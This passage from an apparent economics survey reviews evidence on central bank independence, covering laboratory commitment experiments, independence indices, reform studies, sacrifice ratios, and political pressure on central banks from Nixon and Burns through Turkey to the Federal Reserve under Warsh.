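| Discretion | 75 | 65% | 64% |
| Discretion with a non-binding announcement | 69 | 91% | 73% |
| Forecasters learn afterwards what the central banker chose | 79 | 70% | 61% |
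| Both the announcement and the later disclosure | 78 | 71% | 63% |
| Forecasters learn of the shock beforehand | 75 | 68% | 65% |
| Committee of three central bankers | 67 | 78% | 84% |

Reputation did little to lower inflation in any of the versions without commitment. Impatience cannot easily explain this, because future rounds mattered enough for the best outcome to be sustainable. The players more likely failed to coordinate on the right expectations. Inflation was no lower in the version that told forecasters what the central banker had done, although this information should have helped them tell cheating from bad luck. Forecasters believed announcements at first and predicted too little inflation, which allowed central bankers to hold unemployment down, but this advantage faded as forecasters learned to ignore the announcements.

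In the experiment, unemployment also varied more under discretion than under commitment (a standard deviation of 19.5 compared with 16.6), although in theory a central banker with discretion should use that flexibility to offset shocks and keep unemployment steadier. Central bankers responded to shocks in the right direction but too weakly, and new central bankers often brought new strategies that forecasters had to learn.

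Committees kept inflation and unemployment steadier than single central bankers did, but only one of the eight came close to the best outcome. Committee members also stayed in the job for the whole session, while single central bankers changed with each new game. The experiment therefore can't show whether the discussion or the longer experience helped. If the experience helped, long terms of office could have a similar benefit.

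Duffy and Heinemann argue that the differences between versions of their game are more likely to carry over to real economies than the exact numbers. But the games lasted only about six rounds on average, so a central banker had little time to build a reputation. Forecasters were paid only for accuracy and lost nothing from inflation itself. The central bankers were given the aims of a government tempted to inflate, so the experiment did not test delegation to someone with different aims. The commitment also could not be undone, whereas a real government can repeal a law or dismiss a governor.

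Related experiments also suggest that reputation is unreliable. In labour-market experiments, Healy found that concern for reputation reduced shirking only when people had a large enough incentive to act as if they would return a favour. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, found that commitment problems also mattered in laboratory bargaining over policy. Duffy and Heinemann cite a 2018 experiment by Camille Cornand and Cheick M'baye in which announcing an inflation target brought no benefit if the central bank cared only about inflation, and a modest one if it also cared about output.

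### Whether reputation and delegation reinforce each other

A conservative banker can have a reputation too. In the running example, the banker with an output weight of 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4 percent if she has no reputation. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for her and for the government, assuming one year of distrust after a broken promise.

| Value of next year, δ | Lowest credible inflation under the government | Lowest credible inflation under the conservative banker |
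|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Delegation greatly lowers inflation if the government is impatient. If the government is patient, its own reputation keeps inflation slightly lower than delegation would, because losing people's trust hurts the banker less and she has less reason to protect it. This resembles Jensen's finding that delegation can weaken a government's incentive to keep its word. But a banker with a long term of office may value the future much more than a government facing an election. If the government's δ is 0.25 and hers is 0.95, appointing her lowers the best credible inflation rate from 0.91 percent to zero, provided the government does not interfere.

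An open dismissal is easier to observe than cheating on inflation, so a reputation for leaving the central bank alone is easier to maintain. Unlike in the example with random errors, people would rarely punish an innocent government by mistake.

Legal barriers and reputation can then work together to deter a government from breaking its commitment. Suppose people expect zero inflation because the government has given its central banker Walsh's contract. Cancelling the contract would gain the government 1.33 but lead to a year of distrust, with a loss of 2. If the government gives next year half the weight of this year, that loss offsets 1 of the gain, so court battles, angry voters and other obstacles need to offset only the remaining 0.33. If it gives next year a quarter of the weight, they need to offset 0.83. Reputation can therefore make weak legal protection sufficient, but the protection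 must be stronger when the government is impatient.

Delegation can also weaken the incentive to protect a reputation if it offers an easy way to recover from bad behaviour. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) studies firms that can repair a damaged reputation through reform. In its model, this option always weakens a firm's incentive to behave well. A government might similarly reason that it can inflate now and make its central bank independent later to win back trust. It would lose less by inflating if investors would trust the newly independent bank at once than if they would first wait for several years of low inflation.

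## Whether independent central banks deliver lower inflation

If delegation works as the models predict, countries that insulate their central banks should have lower inflation and no less output on average. Economists first tested this by comparing countries, and later by following countries before and after they changed their laws. Both methods require a measure of how independent a central bank is.

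### Scoring the law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored 16 features of central bank laws in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the most independent. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term of less than four years scores 0. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the combined index, and rules about the governor's appointment, term and dismissal make up a fifth. The rest is split equally between who decides monetary policy and how much priority the law gives to stable prices.

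The index mixes a bank's freedom from the government with the aims the law sets for it. Debelle and Fischer remark that counting a mandate for stable prices as independence makes the link with low inflation almost true by definition. The link is not entirely true by definition because legal provisions don't always lead to effective action.

Argentina shows how far practice can depart from the law. Its central bank governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Across the countries with data, the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how often governors changed.

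Cukierman and colleagues also measured independence in practice by how often central bank governors changed. They suggest that independence suffers once governors change more often than every four or five years, because governors then tend to hold office for less time than politicians. This measure reveals little about industrial countries, none of which averaged more than one change every five years. Low turnover can also mean that a governor does as he is told. Britain changed its governor only about once a decade, although the Bank of England was subordinate to the Treasury. High turnover is ambiguous too, since a government may dismiss a governor because inflation is already high.

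Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, extended the legal approach to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. His 42-criterion index draws on the index of Cukierman and colleagues and on one that Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published in 1991. Those two indices shared only nine criteria. Romelli added questions about the bank's finances and its duty to report. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, calculate that the average score rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–2023. They count 348 reforms since 1972 that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. These reforms give economists many legal changes to study, but the index measures only what the law provides.

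### The early comparisons

Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini compared 18 industrial countries between 1950 and 1989. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their economies grew no more slowly. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found a similar result in 1993 for 16 countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. In *Independence of the central bank*, Issing (2026) credits findings of this kind with persuading many governments to make their central banks independent around 1990.

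The pattern did not extend to poorer countries. The table sorts the countries that Cukierman and colleagues studied into thirds by legal score and gives each third's median inflation rate in the 1980s. The rates are in logarithms, which slightly understates the higher ones.

| Legal independence | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 5% | 19% |
| Middle third | 7% | 11% |
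| Lowest third | 8% | 9% |

Among developing countries, inflation was highest where the law gave the central bank the most independence. Argentina, Nicaragua and Peru all had above-average scores for legal independence and inflation of more than 100 percent a year. Turnover of central bank governors, rather than legal independence, was associated with higher inflation in developing countries.

Even among rich countries, the results were better than Rogoff's theory predicted. In the running example, output swings about a third more widely under the conservative banker than under the government. Alesina and Summers found no wider swings in output in countries with more independent central banks. Debelle and Fischer found that countries with steadier inflation tended to have steadier growth as well. They suspect that countries with independent central banks also have more disciplined governments,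 which cause fewer shocks, and more capable central bank staff. If so, some of the low inflation that economists attributed to independence may have come from better government in general.

Germany and the United States, taken alone, fit Rogoff's prediction. Their economies grew at the same average rate between 1960 and 1992, but Germany had lower and steadier inflation and less steady growth.

### Other causes of low inflation

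Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that financial interests explain both central bank independence and low inflation. Where lenders have political influence, they press for both and defend the central bank. If he is right, making a central bank independent by law would achieve little in a country without such a lobby.

It is hard to test whether central bank independence itself lowers inflation by adding a measure of financial influence to the comparison. If lenders get low inflation by persuading the legislature to insulate the central bank, then the bank's independence is what lowers inflation. But a statistical test might attribute the effect to the lenders, because their influence would predict both the law and the inflation rate.

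Robert Hall argued that Germany's system of wage bargaining, in which the metalworkers' union set the pattern for other industries, did at least as much as the central bank to keep inflation low. Debelle and Fischer cite a wider test by Thomas Havrilesky and James Granato, who added measures of union power, left-wing government and the size of the public sector. None of these measures helped explain inflation once Havrilesky and Granato controlled for central bank independence.

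Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they controlled for other factors, including openness to trade, public debt and past inflation. Openness and the government's need for revenue mattered more. But their sample included many developing countries, where legal scores are a poor measure of how independent central banks are in practice, and this measurement error makes the effect of independence look weaker than it is.

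Because studies had reached conflicting results, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 of them in 2010. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour significant results, but also a genuine negative effect of independence on inflation. Pooling can correct for unpublished results, but not for a mistake that most of the studies share, such as leaving out a country's general dislike of inflation.

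### What follows a change in the law

Studying reforms avoids part of this difficulty, because a country's long-standing dislike of inflation can't explain why its inflation fell after a reform. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan 2026) reports that most recent studies of legal changes find that greater independence goes with lower inflation.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that the effect of central bank independence on inflation should depend on how tightly the political system already constrains politicians. Where constraints are strong, policy was probably not very bad before the reform, and where they are very weak, politicians can ignore the new law. In their data, reforms lowered inflation in countries with intermediate constraints and had little or no effect elsewhere. Government spending also tended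 to rise in the countries where inflation fell. They call this a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one means of getting what they want turn to another. A reform can therefore lower inflation without making the government more restrained overall.

Governments also choose when to reform, and they may do so just as they turn against inflation for other reasons. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque tried to address this problem in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, using data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Governments often copy their neighbours, so the researchers used the independence of other central banks in the region to predict reforms, and then studied the effect of the predicted changes. They had to assume that neighbours' central banks affect a country's inflation only by encouraging it to reform. That could be wrong if hostility to inflation spreads through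 a region along with the reforms.

The study found that reforms slowed the growth of the money supply relative to the economy, but that the full effect took about ten years. The effect came mainly from reforms before 2001. It was not significant in autocracies, which fits the argument that independence does less where constraints on the government are weak. It was also weak or absent in countries with inflation targets, most of which already had very independent central banks.

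Jung and colleagues also report that reforms raised credibility. SUFE's *Why central bank independence matters* (2025) puts the gain from an average reform at 6 percent after ten years. But Jung and colleagues lacked data on inflation expectations for many countries, so they measured credibility by how close actual inflation came to the bank's target. A rise in this measure shows that policy became more successful, not that people believed the promise beforehand.

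Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimate that moving from the lowest quarter of the index to the highest would eventually reduce inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and about 10.3 in a developing one. These figures are large partly because inflation is persistent. If a reform lowers inflation by 1 point in its first year, and 80 percent of each year's inflation carries over to the next, the eventual fall is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 points. If 70 percent carries over, the fall is only 3.3 points, so a small error in estimating persistence makes a big difference. The researchers also estimated the later effects directly, without this calculation, and found similar results.

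A larger effect in developing countries seems to contradict the early comparisons. This may be because the early studies stopped in the 1980s, while developing countries adopted more than half of their reforms after 2009. Many developing countries are also democracies with moderate constraints on their leaders, where Acemoglu and colleagues would expect reform to work best.

Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, examined whether inflation becomes steadier after a central bank gains independence. He compared countries that had made their first large increase in independence, 89 reforms in all, with countries that had not yet reformed. Inflation was no steadier in the first five years. In years five to nine, its standard deviation was about a quarter lower. About a third of that drop occurred because inflation itself was lower, and low inflation tends to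 vary less. By years ten to fourteen, the effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Countries that reformed started with higher inflation, averaging 12.8 percent compared with 8.8 percent in the others, and very high inflation often falls regardless of the law. Vansteenberghe adjusted for the starting level, but he notes that this only partly removes the problem.

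The delay in these studies matters for the theory because a delay of five or ten years suggests that people wait to see how the bank behaves before they believe in low inflation. If a new law made them believe in it immediately, wages and prices should respond within a year or two.

### The Bank of England in May 1997

Financial markets can react much faster. On 6 May 1997, five days after the Labour Party won the British general election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. The government would still choose the inflation target, so the bank gained instrument independence but not goal independence.

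Britain sells both ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices, and the gap between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. For long-term bonds, this gap fell by about half a percentage point soon after the government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates independently. The bank had not yet made a decision under the new arrangement, so investors were responding to the change in who would decide. This is the best evidence that delegation can change expectations by itself, because few other causes could have moved long-term inflation expectations so quickly.

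Part of the fall may reflect greater certainty about inflation rather than lower expected inflation, because the gap also includes compensation for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the same day, which investors may have taken as a sign of toughness. This was a single reform in a country where people could expect the government to respect it. In New Zealand, expectations seem to have fallen only after inflation did.

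### The cost of bringing inflation down

Low inflation after delegation may not result from credibility, because an independent central bank could also raise interest rates until a recession forced inflation down. If credibility helps lower inflation, reducing it should also cause a smaller loss of output.

Suppose people expect inflation of 6 percent, and the central bank announces that it will reduce inflation to 2 percent and does so. In the Barro–Gordon model, output falls by 1 percent for each percentage point that inflation is below what people expected. If everyone believes the announcement, they expect 2 percent and output does not fall. If nobody believes it, output falls by 4 percent, and if expectations move halfway, output falls by 2 percent. A more credible bank should therefore have a lower sacrifice ratio, which is the percentage of a year's GDP lost for each point by which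 inflation falls.

Debelle and Fischer, drawing on work by Laurence Ball, compared this ratio in the United States and in Germany, whose central bank was famous for its credibility.

| Period | Inflation at the start | Fall in inflation (points) | Output lost | Sacrifice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–71 | 5.7% | 2.1 | 6.3% | 2.9 |
| United States, 1974–76 | 9.7% | 4.0 | 9.6% | 2.4 |
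| United States, 1980–84 | 12.1% | 8.8 | 16.2% | 1.8 |
| United States, 1989–93 | 5.0% | 2.0 | 6.1% | 3.0 |
| Germany, 1965–67 | 3.7% | 2.4 | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Germany, 1973–77 | 6.9% | 4.2 | 11.2% | 2.6 |
| Germany, 1981–86 | 5.9% | 6.0 | 21.2% | 3.6 |

Germany gained no visible advantage from its central bank's reputation. In the early 1980s, Germany lost about twice as much output as the United States for each percentage-point reduction in inflation. Debelle and Fischer also compared a larger group of industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks lost significantly more output when they reduced inflation. Posen had found the same in 1993. Debelle and Fischer concluded that independent banks get no "credibility bonus" in labour markets and have to prove their toughness repeatedly.

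One reply is that each point of unexpected disinflation reduces output more when inflation is already low. Where prices have long been stable, firms change them less often and workers may accept longer wage agreements. Suppose that in such a country each unexpected point lowers output by 2 percent, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. If people half believe the central bank when it announces a cut of 4 points, output falls by 4 percent, as much as it would elsewhere if nobody believed the announcement. Credibility would still reduce the loss, but the figures would not show it. The American ratios fit this reply, since they were lowest when inflation started highest. But Debelle and Fischer still found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output after allowing for the starting level of inflation. Controlling for several features of the labour market did not remove the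 link either.

Another possible reply, based on Rogoff's theory, is that a conservative central banker deliberately accepts deeper recessions. That would explain a larger total loss of output even if people believed her completely. It is a weaker explanation for a higher loss per percentage point of disinflation, as in Germany in the early 1980s. But such ratios are rough because they count all the output lost in a period, including losses the central bank did not cause.

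A central bank may also avoid output losses by having less inflation to remove. The sacrifice ratio does not capture this benefit because it covers only periods when inflation is falling.

These replies weaken the test but do not reverse its result, and the evidence from the British bond market is inconclusive. Debelle and Fischer observed that the German central bank seemed far more credible to financial investors than to wage bargainers, but in the models the wage bargainers are the ones who must believe the promise. The evidence fits better with a slower process, in which the law protects officials who are willing to be tough on inflation and people learn to trust them by watching what they do.

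### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Issing calls the price rises after 2020 a notable exception to the low inflation that followed the reforms. These price rises do not by themselves refute the theory, because even the ideal rule in the Barro–Gordon model lets inflation rise after a shock that lowers output, such as the jump in energy prices. Nearly all rich countries had legally independent central banks by then, so there were few countries without one to compare them with.

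Forecasters' uncertainty offers a more direct test of whether credibility survived. Vansteenberghe used a survey in which professional forecasters give probabilities for future inflation in the euro area. When they expected inflation below the European Central Bank's 2 percent target, their uncertainty did not depend on how far below. Above the target, uncertainty rose steadily with each extra point of expected inflation, but only about a quarter as much for inflation five years ahead as for inflation one year ahead. Vansteenberghe argues that if forecasters had doubted the bank's willingness to bring inflation down, they should have been most uncertain about the distant future.

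He concludes that the forecasters trusted the bank's aims but could not tell why inflation was above target. The bank might have been tolerating part of a shock, as it should, or it might have misjudged the economy and let inflation drift. The figures would be the same in either case, and he thinks even the bank could not tell which it was. His data can't separate this doubt from simpler causes, such as energy shocks that are harder to predict when inflation is high. Professional forecasters also follow central banks far more closely than most wage bargainers do.

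In the United States, forecasters become more uncertain when they expect higher inflation, but since 1992 their uncertainty has risen only about a fifth as much as it used to for the same increase in expected inflation. Vansteenberghe attributes this change to the credibility the Federal Reserve gained under Volcker. Congress had not made the Federal Reserve more independent, so the Federal Reserve's conduct probably mattered more than any change in the law.

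American inflation fell from 9 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. A credible central bank should be able to lower inflation like this without raising unemployment much. But energy prices were also falling and supply chains were recovering, which would have lowered inflation without much job loss under a less trusted bank too.

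## What happens when politicians press the central bank

Comparisons of central bank laws reveal little about how officials respond when a president demands lower interest rates. If people are sure the central bank will refuse, the demand should not change what they expect. If they suspect it might give in, they will allow for that when they set wages and prices, and the suspicion can do harm even if the bank refuses.

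Suppose the conservative banker in the running example, whose output weight is 0.1, either ignores the government or gives in and chooses the inflation rate the government wants.

| Chance people give to her giving in | Expected inflation | Output if she gives in | Output if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | +1.07 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.52 | +0.99 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 1.08 | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | −1.45 |

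If nobody expects the central banker to give in to political pressure, giving in raises output by about 1 percent. If everyone expects her to give in, doing so brings only inflation, and refusing causes a recession.

### Nixon and Burns

In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Barack Obama in 2016. He found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials, nearly all with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts and Bill Clinton had 6.

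A president may contact the central bank for advice during a recession rather than to press it, so Drechsel relied on an episode in which the motive seems clear. Nixon partly blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 election, and he wanted easier policy before the election of 1972. In the second half of 1971 he had 34 contacts with Arthur Burns, a friend and former adviser whom he had made chairman of the Federal Reserve, compared with an average of about six per half-year. Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon had sent him a "stern letter" urging him to expand the money supply. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the interest-rate committee favoured tighter policy than Burns proposed, whereas 12 of the 17 after it favoured easier policy.

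To estimate the effects, Drechsel used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several quarterly series from the past values of all of them. The series included contacts, interest rates, prices and output. Whatever the equations fail to predict must come from new shocks, but many combinations of shocks could explain the same prediction errors. Drechsel kept only the combinations that met two conditions. A pressure shock had to raise contacts, lower interest rates and raise prices at the start. It also had to explain more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined. He placed no condition on output so that he could estimate from the data whether pressure produced a boom.

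He found that ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and eventually raised the price level by about 4 percent. At that rate, 17 contacts, half of Nixon's 34, would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. An earlier version of the paper put the figure above 8 percent. All 34 contacts would have raised prices by about 14 percent, while American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981. The calculation also assumes that every contact was an act of pressure.

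The estimated effect on output was close to zero but very imprecise, so a modest boom remains possible. In estimates from data up to 1987, an ordinary interest rate cut of the same size raised output by about 2 percent after two years and had little lasting effect on prices.

Drechsel suspects the difference arises because people can see the pressure. Newspapers reported Nixon's dispute with Burns at the time. When Drechsel required a pressure shock to also increase news coverage, the effect on prices doubled to more than 8 percent. This fits the table, where giving in raises output less when people expect it. The timing fits less well. Professional forecasters began to expect more inflation only about three years after the pressure, so output should have risen in the meantime.

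### How much depends on 1971

Drechsel assumes the first rise in prices as part of the method, so only the later rise is a finding. That finding depends heavily on the condition about Nixon in late 1971. Without it, the estimated effect on prices is close to zero after three quarters. Even with it, the range that Drechsel considers 68 percent likely to contain the effect excludes zero only at some horizons.

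In August 1971, Nixon also ended the dollar's convertibility into gold and imposed wage and price controls, which could also have affected prices. Drechsel checked for this by estimating a general inflation shock in the same months without using the data on contacts, and found that it raised prices only briefly. He got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s. Using a simpler method that gave no special role to any president, he also found that prices rose by 4 to 5 percent. But the effect was weaker when he left out the years before 1951, when the Federal Reserve was formally less independent.

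Burns might also have eased policy without being asked, because he blamed inflation on causes such as union power, as the economist Robert Hetzel argued. The dissenting votes and the diary make it likely that Nixon had some influence, but the 7 percent figure is a rough estimate drawn mainly from one unusual friendship.

### Pressure in other countries

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports to follow 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10 percent of them reportedly faced political pressure, nearly always for looser policy. Banks with strong legal independence often faced it too. Pressure was more common under nationalist or left-wing leaders and where governments faced few checks. In an earlier version of the paper, with data through early 2019, Binder found that 39 percent of the banks had faced pressure at least once.

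Inflation was higher and more persistent where central banks faced political pressure. The pressure may have caused some of this, but high inflation also leads central banks to raise interest rates, which politicians then complain about. Reports of pressure can also miss the most obedient central banks, because a government has no need to press a governor who already does what it wants.

Turkey shows what can happen when a president goes beyond complaints. In 1998 Rasmusen classed Turkey's central bank as an agent of the government, but a 2001 law gave the bank control over interest rates, and inflation fell below 10 percent by 2004. In July 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint the governor by decree. Five governors left office in the next six years.

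| Governor | Left office | Interest rate on leaving | Annual inflation in the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | June 2023 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | February 2024 | 45% | 64.9% |

Naci Ağbal, the governor of Turkey's central bank, nearly doubled the interest rate in four months, and President Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened. From September to December 2021, Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19 to 14 percent, while inflation rose from 20 to 36 percent. Inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022.

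Energy prices and the pandemic raised inflation in most countries in those years, but rarely close to this level. Turkey's economy grew by about 11 percent in 2021 and more than 5 percent in 2022. Part of this growth was recovery from the pandemic, but low interest rates probably added some output too.

After winning the election of May 2023, Erdoğan allowed Erkan and her successor, Fatih Karahan, to raise the interest rate, which reached 50 percent in March 2024. Inflation was still about 31 percent at the end of 2025. It may have fallen slowly because people doubted that the president would leave the new governors alone, having seen him dismiss Ağbal for a similar policy. But past inflation also feeds into wages and rents, which would have slowed the fall under any governor.

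### How markets react to demands for lower rates

Before a central bank decides anything, financial markets can show whether investors expect it to give in. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used three AI language models to search Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 for statements by serving politicians that pressed the Federal Reserve. They kept a classification only if at least two models agreed.

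Each instance of pressure for easier policy lowered the interest rate investors expected in the near future by about one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). If the only possible change is a cut of 25 basis points, this means the chance of a cut rises by 4 percentage points. The effect disappeared beyond three months. The dollar fell, but investors' inflation expectations and market volatility did not change. Pressure for higher rates had no detectable effect.

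Politicians tend to ask for interest rate cuts when the economy is weak, so investors might be reacting to the economy rather than to the pressure. Baretti and colleagues controlled for economic news, but daily data can't capture everything. They found that the reaction was stronger when the Federal Reserve's board was politically aligned with the administration, which bad economic news alone would not explain. Investors seem to think pressure has a slight effect, and a larger one on a president's allies.

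Two studies of Donald Trump's presidencies, summarised by Baretti and colleagues, found different market reactions in his two terms. Francesco Bianchi and co-authors found in 2023 that Trump's first-term tweets about monetary policy lowered expected interest rates, raised share prices and weakened the dollar, as expected if investors foresaw easier policy. In preliminary work on the second term, Frankovic and Karau (2026) found that expected short-term rates and the dollar still fell, but so did share and oil prices, while gold and expected volatility rose. They interpret this as investors seeing more risk in the United States.

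The difference may come from what the president threatened to do. A request for a rate cut leaves the banker and her legal protection in place, so investors need only revise their forecast for the next meeting or two. In his second term, Trump threatened to remove Jerome Powell, then chairman, and tried to remove Lisa Cook. In the running example, a threat that raises the chance of the banker giving in from 10 to 50 percent would double expected inflation. An average over four decades covers mostly milder remarks, so it could hide a strong reaction to a few serious threats.

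Investors' inflation expectations may also be a poor guide in those episodes. Falling oil prices lower expected inflation and could hide an increase caused by doubts about the central bank. Other news may explain part of the second-term pattern, since Trump was announcing large tariffs during some of his attacks on Powell. Economists could test the first explanation by separating demands for a rate cut from threats against officials across the whole period since 1988. If it is right, threats by other presidents should also have unsettled investors, though there may be too few such threats to tell.

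### The Federal Reserve under Kevin Warsh

A president who cannot dismiss officials can still appoint new ones when their terms end. Powell's term as chairman ended on 15 May 2026, and Kevin Warsh took the oath to succeed him a week later. The Senate had confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45, according to Quartz (2026). Powell kept his separate seat as a governor, which denied Trump another vacancy to fill. No departing chair had stayed on as a governor for almost eighty years.

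Warsh called for lower interest rates in 2025 while he was seeking the job (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). Rogoff's candidates may exaggerate their toughness, but a candidate has a reason to sound softer when the president choosing him wants rate cuts. Now that he is in office, Warsh has less need to please Trump, because his term as chairman runs until May 2030, more than a year after Trump's presidency ends.

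The committee's first decisions under Warsh did not give Trump the cuts he wanted. In June it voted unanimously to keep the rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. In July it held again, though three members preferred an increase (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 16 September it voted 12 to 0 to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years (Rogers, 2026). In October it held by 10 votes to 2, with Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, voting for another increase.

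The September rate increase came seven weeks before the midterm elections, which is hard to reconcile with a chairman following the president's wishes. Trump called it "a raise against Trump" (Pringle 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*). But Bolt (2026), in *Trump Still Has Confidence in Kevin Warsh*, reports that Trump also said he had told Warsh to back it. If he did, the vote is weaker evidence that Warsh defied him. Warsh also has only one of twelve votes, and three members already wanted an increase in July, so he might not have won a vote for a cut even if he had sought one.

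There is also some evidence that policy has been too loose. All five dissents in Warsh's first four meetings favoured higher rates, as most did under Burns before the 1972 election, although five votes are too few to establish a pattern. Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September, so the interest rate was barely above inflation. An economist quoted in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino 2026) found the October decision, six days before the elections, "a bit hard to square" with the committee's promise to restore stable prices. But the Iran war had pushed up energy prices, which even an ideal policy would not fully offset, and nobody can observe what Powell would have done in Warsh's place.

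Outsiders also have less information to judge him by. Warsh opposes giving guidance about future interest rates and did not submit a forecast in June. He announced in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that from 2027 some of the committee's eight yearly meetings will cover only strategy, with no vote on rates. Trump says he and Warsh have talked, but Warsh's official records show no such conversations, according to Raw Story's *Mystery swirls over Trump's secret calls with Fed chair* (2026). If the records leave out calls, Drechsel's method would be unreliable for this period.

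On 6 December Trump demanded a "giant" rate cut. Investors still put the chance of a rate increase at the meeting ending on 9 December above 95 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Trump demands 'giant' Fed rate cut* (2026), so they did not expect the committee to give in that week.

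## What insulation costs in democratic accountability

The barriers that keep a government from breaking its promise also keep voters from correcting a mistake or acting on a change of mind. Neither voters who agreed with Trump's demand for a rate cut in December 2026 nor those who thought the Federal Reserve should have raised rates sooner could make it act on their views.

Suppose, in the running example, that the government would lose 2 by overruling its central bank, so it won't do so to gain 1.33 from surprise inflation. If the bank makes a mistake that leaves the country worse off by 1 a year, the government will step in only if it expects the mistake to last more than two years. The barrier therefore does less harm than it might seem to, because surprise inflation pays off only once, while the harm from a bad policy builds up. But the government has to know whether it is correcting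 a lasting mistake or just seeking the gain from surprise inflation. A finance minister facing an election may sincerely believe that high interest rates are a mistake, and voters can't easily check whether they are.

### Officials nobody can vote out

When ministers fail, voters can replace them and keep their faith in the system of government. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that voters have no such remedy when central bankers fail, so public anger may slowly turn against the system itself. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review based on the book, he describes central banking as a third pillar of unelected power, alongside the judiciary and the military.

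Voters keep some slow influence over independent agencies, because elected politicians choose the officials and can change the law. Democracies also accept judges whom nobody can vote out, though judges mainly settle disputes under rules that others wrote. Tucker denies that the need for fair judgement can justify letting an agency write rules. He doesn't think expertise is enough either, since experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister, as Britain's climate committee does.

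### Choices about who gains and who loses

The economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued since the 1990s that central bankers present political choices as technical ones. A higher interest rate helps savers, hurts borrowers and puts some people out of work. The Business Standard's *The death of the central bank myth* makes the same complaint about the early 1980s. According to the article, Volcker understood that ending inflation meant giving up on full employment and permanently weakening American unions.

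Inflation also hurts some people, such as pensioners on fixed incomes, so politicians setting interest rates would still have to choose who loses. A government can use taxes and benefits to compensate the people whom monetary policy hurts. Tucker would keep agencies from making big choices about distribution, but any decision on interest rates will still have some distributional effect.

This does not fully answer Stiglitz, because a bank with a fixed inflation target still decides how fast to reach it. If lowering inflation will cost 10 percent of a year's output in total, the bank could spread the loss over four years or take it all in one. Borrowers, savers and people close to retirement may reasonably disagree about which is better.

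Stiglitz wanted central bank boards to represent more of society, including workers. In the running example, if a broader board raised the bank's weight on output from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss would rise only from 4.92 to 5.07. Raising the weight to society's 0.5 would increase the loss to 6.67.

### Tasks added in a crisis

Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have bought government bonds on a huge scale and gained new powers to regulate banks. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* notes that the public has become more sensitive to what central banks do. Some of their decisions put taxpayers' money at risk. The British Treasury, for example, agreed to cover any losses on the Bank of England's bond purchases and has made large payments since 2022.

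In 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown that it had properly weighed the economic side effects of its bond purchases, although the European Union's Court of Justice had already upheld the programme. Judges could ask the bank for better reasons, but they were poorly placed to provide the political approval that critics thought was missing.

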